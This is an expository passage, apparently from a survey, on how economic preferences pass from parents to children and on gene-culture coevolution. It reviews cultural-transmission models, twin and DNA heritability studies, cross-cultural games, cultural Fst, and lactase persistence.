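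The two versions differ on what it takes to preserve a minority's way of life. Under cultural substitution, families can preserve it by themselves. If family and society reinforce each other, the minority has to keep enough role models around its children, and a temporary loss of members could start a decline that parents cannot reverse. Which version applies probably depends on the preference. Parents can teach a child to enjoy a particular food at home, but it is harder to raise a child to enjoy a team sport that nobody else nearby plays.

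### Whether imperfect empathy can survive natural selection

A parent with imperfect empathy may pass on a preference that leaves the child worse off. In a companion paper, *Agents with imperfect empathy may survive natural selection* (2001), Bisin and Verdier ask whether natural selection would remove such parents. They assume that people inherit their kind of empathy genetically and acquire their preference from what their parents do.

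There are again two preferences, each suited to one of two environments. The environment switches with probability *r* in each generation. People have *H* children if their preference suits the environment and *L* if it does not. Parents with imperfect empathy always pass on their own preference. In this model, perfectly empathetic parents choose whichever preference will let their child have the most children in the current environment, without considering later generations. A child who learns a preference different from the parent's has *c* fewer children, but *c* is small enough that a child who switches to the better-suited preference still has more children than one who keeps the parent's.

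A family line's long-run growth depends on the product of its family sizes across generations. With *H* = 4, *L* = 3 and *c* = 0.8, a line with imperfect empathy is in the right environment half the time, so it grows by an average factor of √(4 × 3) = 3.46 per generation. A line with perfect empathy grows by a factor of 4 when the environment stays the same and 3.2 when it changes. If the environment changes in 30% of generations, this line's average is 4^0.7 × 3.2^0.3 = 3.74, and it eventually outnumbers the lines with imperfect empathy. If the environment changes in 80% of generations, its average falls to 3.35, and the lines with imperfect empathy eventually outnumber it.

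The general threshold is

*r̄* = ln(*H*/*L*) / [ln(*H*/*L*) + ln(*HL*/(*H* − *c*)²)],

which is 0.64 in this example. Imperfect empathy wins if *r* is above it. The cost must also be high enough that *HL* is greater than (*H* − *c*)². Otherwise perfect empathy wins however often the environment changes.

Perfectly empathetic parents lose because each adapts the child to present conditions, and in a volatile environment the next generation will probably bear the burden of switching back. A parent who considered all later descendants would avoid this mistake. Bisin and Verdier reply that natural selection is unlikely to produce concern for such distant relatives.

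The outcome affects how varied preferences are. If perfect empathy wins, everybody holds whichever preference is fittest at the time, and they all switch together. If imperfect empathy wins, lineages with each preference continue side by side, including the one currently at a disadvantage.

The result shows that natural selection can favour imperfect empathy, but this is probably not why human parents have it. The threshold is never below one half, so selection favours imperfect empathy only if the environment is more likely to reverse in each generation than to stay as it is. Social learning does best when the environment changes over tens or hundreds of generations, and under those conditions perfect empathy would win in this model. Parents might have imperfect empathy for a simpler reason, such as finding it hard to imagine enjoying what they dislike.

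### Risk and trust in German families

These models assume that children resemble their parents in what they want. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues tested this in *The Intergenerational Transmission of Risk and Trust Attitudes* (2008), using the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey. They had answers on risk or trust from 3,751 children and both their parents. The children were 25 on average, and most were adults.

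Participants rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, and said how far they agreed with three statements about trusting other people. Willingness to take risks is a preference, while trust also depends on beliefs about other people. Earlier experiments had found that answers to these questions predicted behaviour with real money. People who said they were more willing to take risks were more likely to choose a lottery over a safe payment, and people who said they trusted others more sent more money to a stranger who could keep it.

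If both parents were one standard deviation more willing to take risks, their child was on average 0.32 standard deviations more willing. Mothers and fathers contributed about equally, with coefficients of 0.165 and 0.157. For trust, the coefficients were 0.24 for the mother and 0.16 for the father. Controlling for age, sex and height hardly changed these associations, and adding income, religion, schooling and region lowered the coefficients only modestly, if at all.

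Children also resembled their parents in the specific kinds of risk they took. Children of parents who took risks with money but drove carefully tended to do the same, so the resemblance did not come only from a shared habit of ticking high or low numbers. Relatives probably did not coordinate their answers, because interviewers questioned them separately and the association also appeared among children who had left home.

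Still, parents' attitudes accounted for only 7% of the variation in children's willingness to take risks and 12% of the variation in trust. The true figures are probably higher, since attitudes are hard to measure precisely with a few survey questions. But even with a generous allowance for this, most of the differences between people in these attitudes do not come from differences between their parents.

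Parents also resembled each other. The coefficient between spouses was about 0.34 for risk and 0.50 for trust, and couples who had married that year or the year before were already similar. Bisin and Verdier's theory predicts this, because someone who wants a child with the same preferences has reason to marry a person who shares them. People might equally want a similar partner for their own life together, so the finding does not show that they chose a spouse with children in mind.

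### Peers and the local environment

The random role model in Bisin and Verdier's equations stands for everyone outside the family. Dohmen and colleagues looked for this influence by adding the average attitude in the child's region, one of 97 in Germany, to their regression. The average excludes the child's own answer. The table gives the coefficients when the regression includes both the parents' attitudes and the regional average.

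| | Child's willingness to take risks | Child's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Mother's attitude | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Father's attitude | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Average attitude in the region | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The regional association was only slightly weaker among children who still lived with their parents and so had probably not chosen where to live. In another test, the researchers replaced each parent 500 times with a random adult from the same region. The children resembled these adults a little, but far less than they resembled their own parents.

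The regional coefficients fit the idea that people learn from those around them, but they do not prove it. A local factory closure could make everybody in a region more cautious even if nobody copied anyone else. A regional average also combines teachers, neighbours and friends of all ages, so it does not isolate how much young people learn from their peers.

More recent research has examined environmental preferences. A 2024 study by Liu and Kaida of 815 parent-child pairs in Japan and China found that parents' and children's attitudes and behaviour towards the environment were positively correlated. Studies in Italy and China found similar associations. *Intergenerational associations between parental low-carbon concern and early adolescents’ low-carbon consumption behaviors* lists these results in a table as support for transmission from one generation to the next, although most of the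 studies in the table compared parents and children at a single time.

Such studies cannot show who influenced whom. *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* describes parents as a "stabiliser" of culture, but also cites research in which daughters encouraged their parents to buy environmentally friendly products and adolescents changed their parents' attitudes to immigrants. When parents adopt a preference their child learned at school, family members become more alike even though the family's preferences have changed. In the Bisin-Verdier model this never happens, because adults' preferences are fixed by the time they have children.

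Children's influence on their parents is less likely to explain the German results on risk. For example, parents' willingness to take risks in their careers predicted their children's, and many parents had made their main career choices before the children were born. But nearly all the children were adults when their parents answered the survey, so they could have affected how their parents described themselves.

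### Why resemblance does not reveal its cause

Genes and upbringing can produce the same correlation between parents and children. Suppose that genetic differences account for 32% of the variation in willingness to take risks, that their effects add up, and that upbringing makes no difference. Each parent passes on half of their genes, so each parent's coefficient would be about 0.16, as in Germany. The coefficients would be the same if genes made no difference and children learned equally from both parents, with each extra point in a parent's score raising the child's score by 0.16 points. Any mixture of the two could also fit.

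The Bisin-Verdier equations have the same ambiguity. When the example settles at 60%, the correlation between parent and child is 0.24, which is also the probability that a parent passes on the preference directly. That probability could equally describe a child who inherits a disposition genetically or one whose parents work hard to instil it. But genetic inheritance would not become more reliable when a preference was rare. If children in small minorities resemble their parents more closely than children in majorities do, cultural substitution is a better explanation than genes alone.

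Some details of the German results also suggest that upbringing matters. Firstborn children resembled their parents in willingness to take risks slightly more than later children did, with the correlation falling by about 0.02 or 0.03 for each step down the birth order. Genes would not explain this difference, because full siblings share, on average, the same proportion of genes with each parent. Children's trust was also more closely related to their mother's trust than to their father's. Simple genetic inheritance would not predict that, but it might happen because mothers spend more time with young children.

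In 2008 Dohmen and colleagues wrote that their data were poorly suited to separating genes, imitation and deliberate upbringing. But in the final version, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2012) concluded that socialisation was important, partly because parents and children resembled each other more in some kinds of family than in others. This is evidence that upbringing contributes, but it doesn't show how much. To measure that, researchers need cases in which genes and upbringing vary separately, such as twins, adopted children and migrants.

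The effects of genes and upbringing may not simply add together. *Associations of genetic variants for educational success with risk and time preferences* reports that the link between these variants and people's patience and willingness to take risks varies with the environment they grew up in. Children with the same variants may therefore develop different preferences in different homes, and the same home may affect two siblings differently.

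## How much of the variation in preferences is genetic and how much cultural

Studies of twins, adopted children and DNA can help researchers separate the effects of genes and upbringing on differences between people within one society. Why one society differs from another is a separate question. In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrated the distinction by imagining a handful of seed, half sown in rich soil and half in poor soil, with the soil uniform within each plot. All the differences in plant height within a plot are then genetic, but the difference in average height between the plots comes from the soil. In the same way, genes could explain all the differences in patience among Danes and among Italians, even if the gap between the average Dane and the average Italian were entirely cultural.

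Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population and environment, that is statistically associated with genetic differences. A preference can therefore have low heritability even when people have it because of their genes. For example, nearly everyone has the genes that make humans like sweet food, so those genes explain little of why some people like sweets slightly more than others.

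### How twin studies work

Identical twins have the same DNA. Non-identical twins share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. If those genes affect a preference, identical twins should be more alike in that preference than non-identical twins.

The usual model divides the variation into three shares that add up to 1. *A* comes from genes whose effects add together, *C* from the surroundings that make twins alike, and *E* from everything else, including errors of measurement. The correlation between identical twins is then *r*ᵢ = *A* + *C*, and the correlation between non-identical twins is *r*ₙ = *A*/2 + *C*. Subtracting one from the other and doubling the result gives Falconer's formula for heritability:

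*A* = 2(*r*ᵢ − *r*ₙ).

If identical twins correlate at 0.40 and non-identical twins at 0.25, for example, then *A* is 0.30, *C* is 0.10 and *E* is 0.60.

The formula assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than non-identical twins' in ways that affect the preference. If people treat identical twins more alike and this raises their correlation by 0.05, the estimate of heritability rises by 0.10. Kettlewell, Tymula and Yoo (2023), in *The Heritability of Economic Preferences*, studied 560 pairs of Australian twins and found that the identical twins had lived together about two years longer on average than the non-identical twins. Pairs who had lived together longer were not reliably more alike in their preferences, which is reassuring, but identical twins may also have more friends in common, and teachers may treat them more alike.

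Other departures from the assumptions of the twin method lower the estimate of heritability. Spouses in Germany had similar attitudes to risk. If they are also genetically similar, their non-identical twin children share more than half of the relevant genes. If the twins shared 60%, Falconer's formula would give four fifths of the true heritability.

### Risk, giving and patience

In *Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking*, Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues (2009) used experiments to measure Swedish twins' preferences and estimated that genetic differences explain about 20% of the variation. To measure attitudes to risk, they had 307 identical and 135 non-identical pairs make six choices between a certain payment and an even chance of winning 100 kronor. Genes accounted for 16% of the variation in these choices, the environment the twins shared for about 9%, and everything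 else for 75%. When the twins rated their own willingness to take risks, the genetic share was 29%.

Heritability estimates from twin studies of other social preferences vary. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer, with rejection leaving both with nothing. In *Heritability of ultimatum game responder behavior*, Wallace, Cesarini and colleagues (2007) estimated that genes account for more than 40% of the variation in which offers people reject. In the trust game, a player can send money to a stranger, who receives a larger sum and may return some of it. In *Heritability of cooperative behavior in the trust game*, Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues (2008) estimated that genes account for about 10% to 20% of the variation in how people play.

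All these games involve small sums, but people seem to differ in similar ways when far more money is at risk. After a pension reform, Swedish adults had to choose from a large menu of investment funds. Cesarini, Johannesson and Lichtenstein, in *Genetic Variation in Financial Decision–Making*, matched these choices to the Swedish twin registry and attributed about 25% of the variation in portfolio risk to genes. A portfolio also reflects what its owner knows about finance, so the 25% figure is not purely a measure of preference.

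Kettlewell and colleagues combined the existing twin studies of risk-taking and estimated that genetic differences account for 25% of the variation in people's choices and 24% of the variation in how they describe their own risk-taking. The figure for choices is less certain than its confidence interval of 20% to 30% suggests, because one British study, whose estimate was much more precise than the others, received 64% of the weight. Their later *An analysis of heritability in preferences using behavioral models of decision-making* reports a figure of 36% when the studies are weighted almost equally.

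In most of these studies the shared environment (*C*) explains little or nothing. Upbringing may still matter, because *C* includes only influences that make siblings alike. If parents encourage one twin and restrain the other, the effect counts towards *E*. A norm that every Swedish family teaches also contributes nothing to *C*, because it does not make Swedes differ from one another. The German parents' answers on risk predicted their children's somewhat better than would be expected if genes were the only cause and heritability were 24%, though the two kinds of study used different samples and questions.

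*E* is probably too high as well. Someone who misreads a question or gets bored will answer differently from an identical twin with the same preference, and the model counts this noise as an effect of unshared experience. Kettlewell and colleagues cite an estimate that noise makes up around 40% of the variation in risk preferences that experiments measure. If so, genes that account for 25% of the measured variation would account for 25/60, or 42%, of the variation in the underlying preference.

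Kettlewell and colleagues gave 560 pairs of twins repeated choices for real money, and estimated the noise in those choices separately from aversion to risk. In their most general models, genes explained 36% to 48% of the variation in aversion to risk, and the shared family environment 8% to 15%.

Their results for patience were much less stable. Earlier twin studies gave an average heritability of 38%, with a confidence interval from 16% to 59%. In Kettlewell and colleagues' preferred model, genes explained none of the variation and the shared environment explained 33%. When they left out the adjustment for attitudes to risk, the genetic share returned and the shared environment's share disappeared. The adjustment matters because a person may take 70 dollars today over 100 next month without being impatient, if the first 70 dollars are worth much more to that person than the next 30. The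 earlier studies may therefore have measured the heritability of attitudes to risk. But the study had only 159 non-identical pairs and its estimates changed greatly between models, so it would be rash to conclude that patience has no genetic component.

### Adopted children

Adoptees inherit their genes from one set of parents and are raised by another. The economist Sandra Black and her colleagues used Swedish records to compare adoptees' investments with those of both sets of parents. The adoptees' willingness to hold shares was related to that of their biological parents, but more strongly to that of their adoptive parents.

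This seems to conflict with the twin studies, in which the shared environment has little effect. Part of the explanation may be that parents can teach a child how to buy shares, or leave the child money to invest, without changing the child's attitude to risk. Adoption agencies also choose families carefully, so adoptive homes vary less than other homes, which would lead adoption studies to understate the effect of upbringing in the wider population. The biological mother also provides the environment before birth, so a child's resemblance to her may not be entirely genetic.

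### Evidence from DNA

In genome-wide association studies, researchers measure hundreds of thousands of places where people's DNA commonly differs and test whether each is associated with a trait. In 2019 Richard Karlsson Linnér and colleagues studied risk tolerance in more than 900,000 people, most of whom had said whether they would describe themselves as someone who takes risks. They found 99 places associated with risk tolerance. All the measured variants together accounted for only about 5% of the variation, or 16% when the researchers combined several questions about risky behaviour.

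Both figures are well below those from twin studies. A single yes-or-no answer measures attitudes to risk poorly, and the usual genetic tests miss rare variants. For height, most of the gap closes when researchers sequence the whole genome. Twin studies may also overestimate heritability. It is not clear how much each of these problems contributes to the gap for risk tolerance.

An association between a genetic variant and a preference does not show that the variant affects the preference. If a variant happens to be common in a region where parents raise their children to be cautious, it will predict caution across the country even if it has no effect. A variant might also affect how parents behave, and so be associated with their children's preferences partly through the home they provide.

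Comparing siblings removes much of this confusion. At each place in the genome, a child receives one of the mother's two copies and one of the father's at random, which is close to an experiment within every family. Benjamin, Cesarini and colleagues explain in *Social-Science Genomics* that geneticists had to give up such designs to obtain the very large samples they needed, and that DNA from whole families now makes them possible again. When Laurence Howe and colleagues compared about 178,000 siblings in 2022, the genetic associations with educational attainment shrank by nearly half, and those with height by only about a tenth. The size of the correction is less well established for preferences such as risk tolerance, but the education result shows that it can be large for behaviour.

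Genes may also affect a preference indirectly. A polygenic index adds up many genetic variants, each weighted by its association with a trait. Graeber, Maneein and Schröder (2026), in *Genes, Cognitive Skills, and Preferences*, report that people with a higher index for cognitive ability are more averse to risk and more inclined to help others, but not consistently more patient. They controlled for family background, which reduces confounding less than comparing siblings does. If the result holds up, some of the genetic influence on risk-taking found in twin studies may come from genes that affect how people reason about a gamble rather than how much they enjoy one.

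### Experiments in fifteen small-scale societies

None of this explains why societies differ. The best-known experimental evidence comes from *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005), for which anthropologists and economists ran the ultimatum game and similar games in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In the ultimatum game, a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

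People did not behave like that in any of the societies, but their behavior varied widely. The Machiguenga of Peru offered about a quarter of the money on average and hardly ever refused a low offer. The whalers of Lamalera in Indonesia offered more than half. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people rejected offers of more than half, possibly because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to the giver.

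An earlier account of the project, *In Search of Homo Economicus*, reports that people cooperated more in societies where they traded more in markets and gained more by working together. These two features explained a substantial part of the differences between the groups, but individuals' economic circumstances did not explain their behaviour. With only 15 societies, the relationship could depend heavily on one or two of them. It is also unclear whether markets make people fairer or people who deal fairly with strangers find it easier to set up markets.

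For the Global Preference Survey, published in 2018, Armin Falk and colleagues asked 80,000 people in 76 countries about patience, risk, altruism, trust, and the readiness to return favours and to punish unfairness. Countries differed substantially in all of these, but these differences made up only around a tenth of the total variation. The true share is probably higher, because random measurement errors add to the differences between individuals but largely cancel out in national averages. If 40% of the total variation were noise, the share between countries would rise from 10% to 10/60, or about 17%. Most of the variation would still be between people in the same country.

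### Measuring differences between groups

Geneticists measure how far groups differ with a statistic called *F*ₛₜ, the share of the total variation that lies between groups. For two groups of equal size, in which shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of people have a variant, the average share is *p̄* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2 and

*F*ₛₜ = [(*p*₁ − *p*₂)/2]² / [*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)].

*F*ₛₜ is the variance between the groups divided by the total variance. Suppose 20% of one group and 80% of another follow a food taboo. The average is 0.5, so *F*ₛₜ = 0.3²/0.25 = 0.36. If a gene variant has frequencies of 0.45 and 0.55 in the same two groups, *F*ₛₜ = 0.05²/0.25 = 0.01. The statistic is 0 when the frequencies are equal, and 1 when everybody in one group has the variant and nobody in the other does.

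In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath used answers to the World Values Survey to calculate cultural *F*ₛₜ between neighbouring countries, and compared it with genetic *F*ₛₜ. Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna report in *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability* that the cultural differences were about ten times as large as the genetic ones. *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity* illustrates how this can happen with a simulation in which groups came to differ greatly in how much they cooperated while remaining genetically very similar.

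Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, measured 49 cultural traits among 759 members of herding peoples in Kenya. Cultural *F*ₛₜ, the share of cultural variation that lies between groups, ranged from 0.087 to 0.215 between ethnic groups, and from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans or territorial sections within them. A value of 0.215 would arise if 27% of one group and 73% of another held the same belief, and roughly four fifths of the variation would still lie within the groups.

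The comparison between cultural and genetic *F*ₛₜ has several weaknesses. Survey researchers tend to ask about matters on which people disagree, whereas geneticists average over many variants that have no known effect on behaviour. Cultural *F*ₛₜ also measures differences in people's answers whether or not they learned those answers from each other. For example, people in a poor country may worry more about money because they have less of it.

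Two groups can differ genetically in a preference even when genetic *F*ₛₜ is low. Suppose 100 variants each raise a person's willingness to take risks by the same small amount, and each has a frequency of 0.45 in one group and 0.55 in the other. *F*ₛₜ is 0.01 for every variant. If the same group has the higher frequency every time, the groups' averages will differ by nearly three standard deviations. If each group has the higher frequency about half the time, as we would expect by chance, the typical difference is only about 0.3 standard deviations. A large genetic difference would therefore require selection to have pushed most of the variants in the same direction.

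Researchers cannot tell whether a difference in preferences between populations is genetic simply by comparing the populations' polygenic indexes. Uchiyama and colleagues cite a finding that indexes derived from people of European ancestry have only 42% of the effect size in people of African ancestry that they have in people of European ancestry. A difference in the average index could therefore reflect how researchers built the index.

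Bell, Richerson and McElreath wanted to know whether competition between groups could favour cooperation. *F*ₛₜ is a fairly direct guide to this if each cooperator adds the same benefit to the group. But the benefit often depends on how many others cooperate, and *Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* shows that a higher *F*ₛₜ can then make cooperation harder to establish.

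### Evoked culture

Evolutionary psychologists can explain differences between societies without appealing to genetic differences or cultural transmission. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides imagined identical jukeboxes, each stocked with thousands of songs and built to choose among them by place and date. The jukeboxes in one city would play the same song and those in another city a different one, although none had copied any other. Tooby and Cosmides suggested that human minds work similarly. If people everywhere have the same evolved responses, those who live in the same conditions will come to want the same things. They called the result evoked culture.

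The theory is most convincing when it predicts which conditions should produce which preference. Success in hunting depends heavily on luck, so hunters who share meat insure each other against bad days. Success in gathering depends more on effort, so people who share what they gather risk supporting the lazy. The Ache of Paraguay share meat throughout the band but keep more of their gathered food within the family. A general taste for generosity would not explain why they treat the two foods differently. In a comparison of 29 cultures, Steven Gangestad and David Buss found that people cared more about a partner's looks in places with more parasites. They had predicted this, reasoning that good looks are a sign of health.

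Evoked culture also fits the low genetic *F*ₛₜ between societies, and it explains why unrelated peoples who face similar problems often have similar customs. The results of the games in the 15 societies are consistent with it too, since people might respond to markets and the returns to cooperation. However, if taking part in markets made people offer more, the individuals who traded most should have made the highest offers, and they did not. The researchers' explanation is that players applied the norms of their group. A defender of evoked culture could answer that people in the same village live in much the same conditions, which leaves little individual variation to detect.

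A more informative comparison is between people who live in the same conditions but whose ancestors did not. In *Not By Genes Alone*, Richerson and Boyd describe the anthropologist Sonya Salamon's research on two farming communities in Illinois, about twenty miles apart and with similar soils. The descendants of German Catholics saw farming as a way of life and wanted their children to continue it, while the descendants of Yankee settlers saw a farm as a business and were willing to sell at the right price. The soil and climate cannot have produced these opposite preferences, although a family that owns its land does face different choices from one that rents.

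The economists Raquel Fernández and Alessandra Fogli ran a similar test on a larger scale, studying American-born women whose parents had come from different countries. Women whose parents came from countries where more women had jobs in 1950 were more likely to work, and those whose parents came from countries with larger families had more children. All of them had grown up in the United States, so present conditions there cannot easily explain the differences between them.

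These women differed in their genes as well as in what their families had taught them. But the relationship was stronger among groups whose members tended to live near each other, as we would expect if the women also learned from neighbours of the same background. Preferences about family size have also changed too quickly in many countries for genetic change to be the cause. Cultural transmission therefore seems to be the best explanation for much of the pattern, though not all of it.

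Evoked and transmitted culture can also work together. A drought may lead one family to store more grain, and the neighbours may copy them. But if the children are still storing extra grain fifty years after the rains return, the drought can no longer explain the preference.

### Why heritability depends on culture

Suppose the variation in some preference comes from genes and from everything else, and we can measure both in the same units. The table shows three societies in which people have exactly the same genes.

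| Society | Variance from genes | Variance from everything else | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each family teaches its own values | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Schools teach everyone the same values | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Schools do the same, and a strict norm halves the effect of every gene | 5 | 20 | 20% |

Heritability is higher in the second society than in the first because people's upbringings are more alike, although genes have the same effect. In the third society, genes have half that effect, so the variance they cause is a quarter as large. Heritability is nevertheless the same in the third society as in the first, so we cannot infer from heritability alone how strongly genes affect the preference.

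Uchiyama and colleagues describe a real case that resembles the difference between the first two societies. In kindergarten, the heritability of reading and spelling scores was 0.84 among Australian twins and 0.33 among Swedish and Norwegian twins. A year later, the figures were 0.80 and 0.79. Australian children learn to read in kindergarten, but Scandinavian children at the time of the study began formal lessons a year later, so until then their skill depended much more on what their parents taught them. Once school gave everyone similar lessons, genes accounted for more of the remaining differences.

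A norm can also hide the effects of genes, which Uchiyama and colleagues call masking. They expect strict rules about childbearing, such as a one-child policy, to make fertility less heritable, because people with different inclinations then have similar numbers of children. The heritability of fertility in the United States rose considerably in the mid-twentieth century. Uchiyama and colleagues attribute the rise to the spread of new values that made more choices acceptable, so people could act on inclinations that earlier norms had suppressed.

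No fixed percentage of a preference is genetic or cultural. For example, where nobody cooks with chilli, people whose genes make it burn less eat the same food as everyone else, and the genes make no difference. Where everyone cooks with it, they may come to love it while their more sensitive neighbours only tolerate it. This difference depends on the genes and the cuisine together, so we cannot attribute one share of it to genes and the rest to cuisine.

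Heritability also depends on how we draw the boundaries of the population. Suppose that two communities each have a variance of 10 from genes and 10 from everything else, so heritability is 50% in both. If we combine them and the differences in their customs add another 10 to the variance, heritability falls to 10/30, or 33%. Uchiyama and colleagues warn that national twin registries may contain hidden clusters of this kind, divided by religion, class or region.

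Political change can alter how closely children's preferences resemble their parents' within a few years. In *Preparing Kids for Capitalism*, Doepke and Klasing (2026) studied East German families before and after reunification. The correlation between parents and children in risk tolerance fell by more than a third, while the correlations in trust and patience rose. Genes cannot have changed in that time. Doepke and Klasing argue that parents deliberately prepared their children for a market economy, where taking risks paid better, and that families had more influence on trust and patience once the state withdrew from raising children. The children may also have noticed the new opportunities themselves, which would have weakened the correlation in risk tolerance without their parents' effort.

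Most twin studies cover a narrow range of cultures. Uchiyama and colleagues cite a review of nearly all twin studies published between 1958 and 2012, in which 94% of the pairs came from Western populations and 4% from China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The estimate that genes account for about a quarter of the variation in risk-taking comes mostly from Western twins, and it could be quite different among Machiguenga farmers or Turkana herders.

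## How genes and culture change each other, and where they pull apart

Culture can change which genes people carry and how much difference those genes make. The ability to digest milk is the best-documented case. Infants produce lactase, an enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk, but most people stop producing it during childhood. Adults who keep producing it have lactase persistence, which in Europe comes mainly from one genetic variant.

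### Dairying and the digestion of milk

In the usual account, dairying and the ability to digest milk reinforced each other. After farmers began to milk their animals, adults with a gene variant that let them digest milk got more food from the herd and raised more children, so the variant spread. As more people could drink milk, dairy animals became more useful and people kept more of them, which made the variant more valuable.

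The first part of this account is well supported. *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* (Itan, Powell and colleagues, 2009) notes that the variant was very rare or absent among the early farmers of central Europe, and would hardly have helped people without fresh milk. Dairying also seems to have come before the variant in Turkey and Britain, according to *Evolution of Lactase Persistence*, though some dairying populations never evolved the trait.

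Evershed and colleagues (2022), in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, tested the rest of the loop. They assembled 6,899 residues of animal fat from pottery at 554 sites, used the carbon in each residue to tell milk from meat, and compared the results with DNA from more than 1,700 ancient people. The earliest known carrier of the lactase persistence variant lived around 4700–4600 BC, but the variant remained uncommon until about 2000 BC. The table gives their estimates of its advantage per 28-year generation.

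| Region | Advantage per generation | Frequency of the variant today |
|---|---|---|
| British Isles | 1.0–6.3% | 75% |
| Baltic region | 1.2–3.9% | 58% |
| Rhine and Danube | 0.6–2.5% | 40% |
| Mediterranean Europe | 0.7–2.1% | 26% |
| Central Asia | 0.4–1.8% | 9% |
| Southwest Asia | 0.2–3.3% | 5% |
| All regions together | 1.1–1.7% | |

This is very strong selection for a human gene, but it is slow by cultural standards. If each copy of the variant left 1.4% more copies per generation, the variant would take about 330 generations, or over 9,000 years, to rise from 1% to 50% under the replicator equation. With a 3% advantage, it would take roughly 4,400 years.

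Evershed and colleagues found that milk use predicted the variant's spread no better than an assumption of constant selection everywhere. Under the usual account, the variant should have spread fastest where and when people used the most milk. They had checked on simulated data that their method would detect such a link if it existed. People in Europe already used milk widely at the start of farming there, when almost no adult could digest lactose.

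The feedback from the gene to more dairying also looks weak. In the UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 people, 92% of participants without lactase persistence mainly used cow's milk, compared with 93% of those with it. The variant made no meaningful difference to how long people lived or how many children they had. In China, where few adults have the trait, milk consumption has risen more than 25-fold in five decades.

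Evershed and colleagues suggest that milk did most harm to people who were already starving or ill. The diarrhoea it can cause is a nuisance to a healthy adult but can kill someone who is severely malnourished, and farmers were more likely to drink fresh milk when their crops had failed. In crowded settlements, infections would have caused further fluid loss. The DNA data were 689 times more probable if selection followed swings in population size, a sign of famine, than if selection was constant, and 284 times more probable if it followed the density of settlement, a sign of disease. These ratios show only that both explanations fit better than constant selection, and populations also shrink for reasons other than famine, such as war.

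An older explanation also remains plausible. The calcium in milk would have helped most in northern regions where people make little vitamin D from sunlight. Sunlight also predicted the variant's spread better than a model of constant selection did, but this could partly reflect migration, because sunlight and the routes by which people settled Europe both vary with latitude. *1,000 ancient genomes uncover 10,000 years of natural selection in Europe* supports the calcium explanation with evidence that selection acted on genes related to vitamin D in the same period.

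The timing is also uncertain. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* infers strong selection until about 100 generations ago and then a decline. *Leveraging ancient DNA to uncover signals of natural selection in Europe* detects selection only in samples from the historical period, not in those from the Bronze and Iron Ages. Until geneticists reconcile these dates, linking the spread of the variant to any particular famine or epidemic would be risky.

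Dairying therefore changed human genes, but there is little evidence that the genes then did much to increase dairying. One reason may be that herders could turn milk into yogurt or cheese. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* explains that this lowers the amount of lactose, so adults without the trait can eat these foods. This may partly explain why milk is a common food on the Mongolian steppe, where lactose tolerance has never been common (Callaway, 2022, *How Humans’ Ability to Digest Milk Evolved from Famine and Disease*).

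Other diets have left similar traces. *Darwin in Mind* cites a finding that people from populations with starchy diets have, on average, more copies of a gene for a starch-digesting enzyme in saliva. A case closer to preferences is a gene variant associated with poor alcohol metabolism. Selection on this variant grew stronger in East Asia between 150 and 100 generations ago. People who process alcohol poorly often feel ill when they drink, so selection may have favoured a dislike of drinking, but nobody has established that this is why the variant spread.

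Cultural inheritance can alter the traces that selection leaves in the genome, which complicates any attempt to infer selection from them. *Signatures of selection with cultural interference* (Fogarty and Otto, 2024) explores this problem with models. Suppose the families who carried a genetic variant also happened to teach their children a better way of storing grain. The variant would spread along with the practice, and a geneticist could easily conclude that the variant itself was useful.

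### How fast each system changes

A practice can change genes only if it lasts for many generations, as dairying did. Whether most culture is that stable depends on how fast it changes, which Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, set out to measure. He took 573 rates of change from the archaeological record, such as the length of arrowheads, the thickness of pots and the width of clay pipe stems, and compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of living and fossil animals. He measured both in darwins:

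rate = |ln *x*₂ − ln *x*₁| / Δ*t*,

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the average sizes at the beginning and end, and Δ*t* is the time between them in millions of years. If arrowheads lengthen from 50 to 55 mm in 200 years, the rate is 0.0953/0.0002, or about 477 darwins.

Averaging the rates would be misleading, because change looks faster over short intervals. If pots grow thicker for fifty years and thinner for the next fifty, measuring them only at the start and end of the century will show no change. Perreault therefore fitted a line to each set of rates and compared the lines at equal intervals.

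| Interval | Animals | Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 14,707 darwins (a change of 1.5%) | 21,989 darwins (2.2%) |
| 1,000 years | 61 darwins (6%) | 349 darwins (42%) |

Technologies changed about one and a half times as fast as the animals did over a year, and nearly six times as fast over a millennium. Many of the animals reproduce within months, so this comparison understates how much faster human culture changes than human genes. When Perreault measured change per generation, counting a human generation as 20 years, technologies changed faster at every interval.

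The data have weaknesses. Archaeologists often cannot tell whether residents changed their pots quickly or newcomers with different pots replaced the residents, so Perreault used only places that seemed to have a continuous population. That probably left out some of the fastest cultural changes. Some of the short-term changes in animals may have been responses to food or climate without genetic change. Tool sizes may also be a poor guide to norms and institutions, as Perreault acknowledges, let alone to preferences.

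Later measurements of modern culture found a smaller difference between the pace of cultural and genetic change. Ben Lambert and colleagues compared changes in pop songs, novels, medical articles and cars with changes in a dozen animals, including Darwin's finches, according to Inside Science. Scientific American reports that culture changed at about the same pace as many of the animal populations. But biologists had chosen those animals because they hoped to see them evolve, so the animals' pace probably represents the upper limit of genetic change. Lambert and colleagues attribute culture's slow pace to forces that keep much of it stable, according to Cosmos' *Modern culture actually isn't evolving that quickly*.

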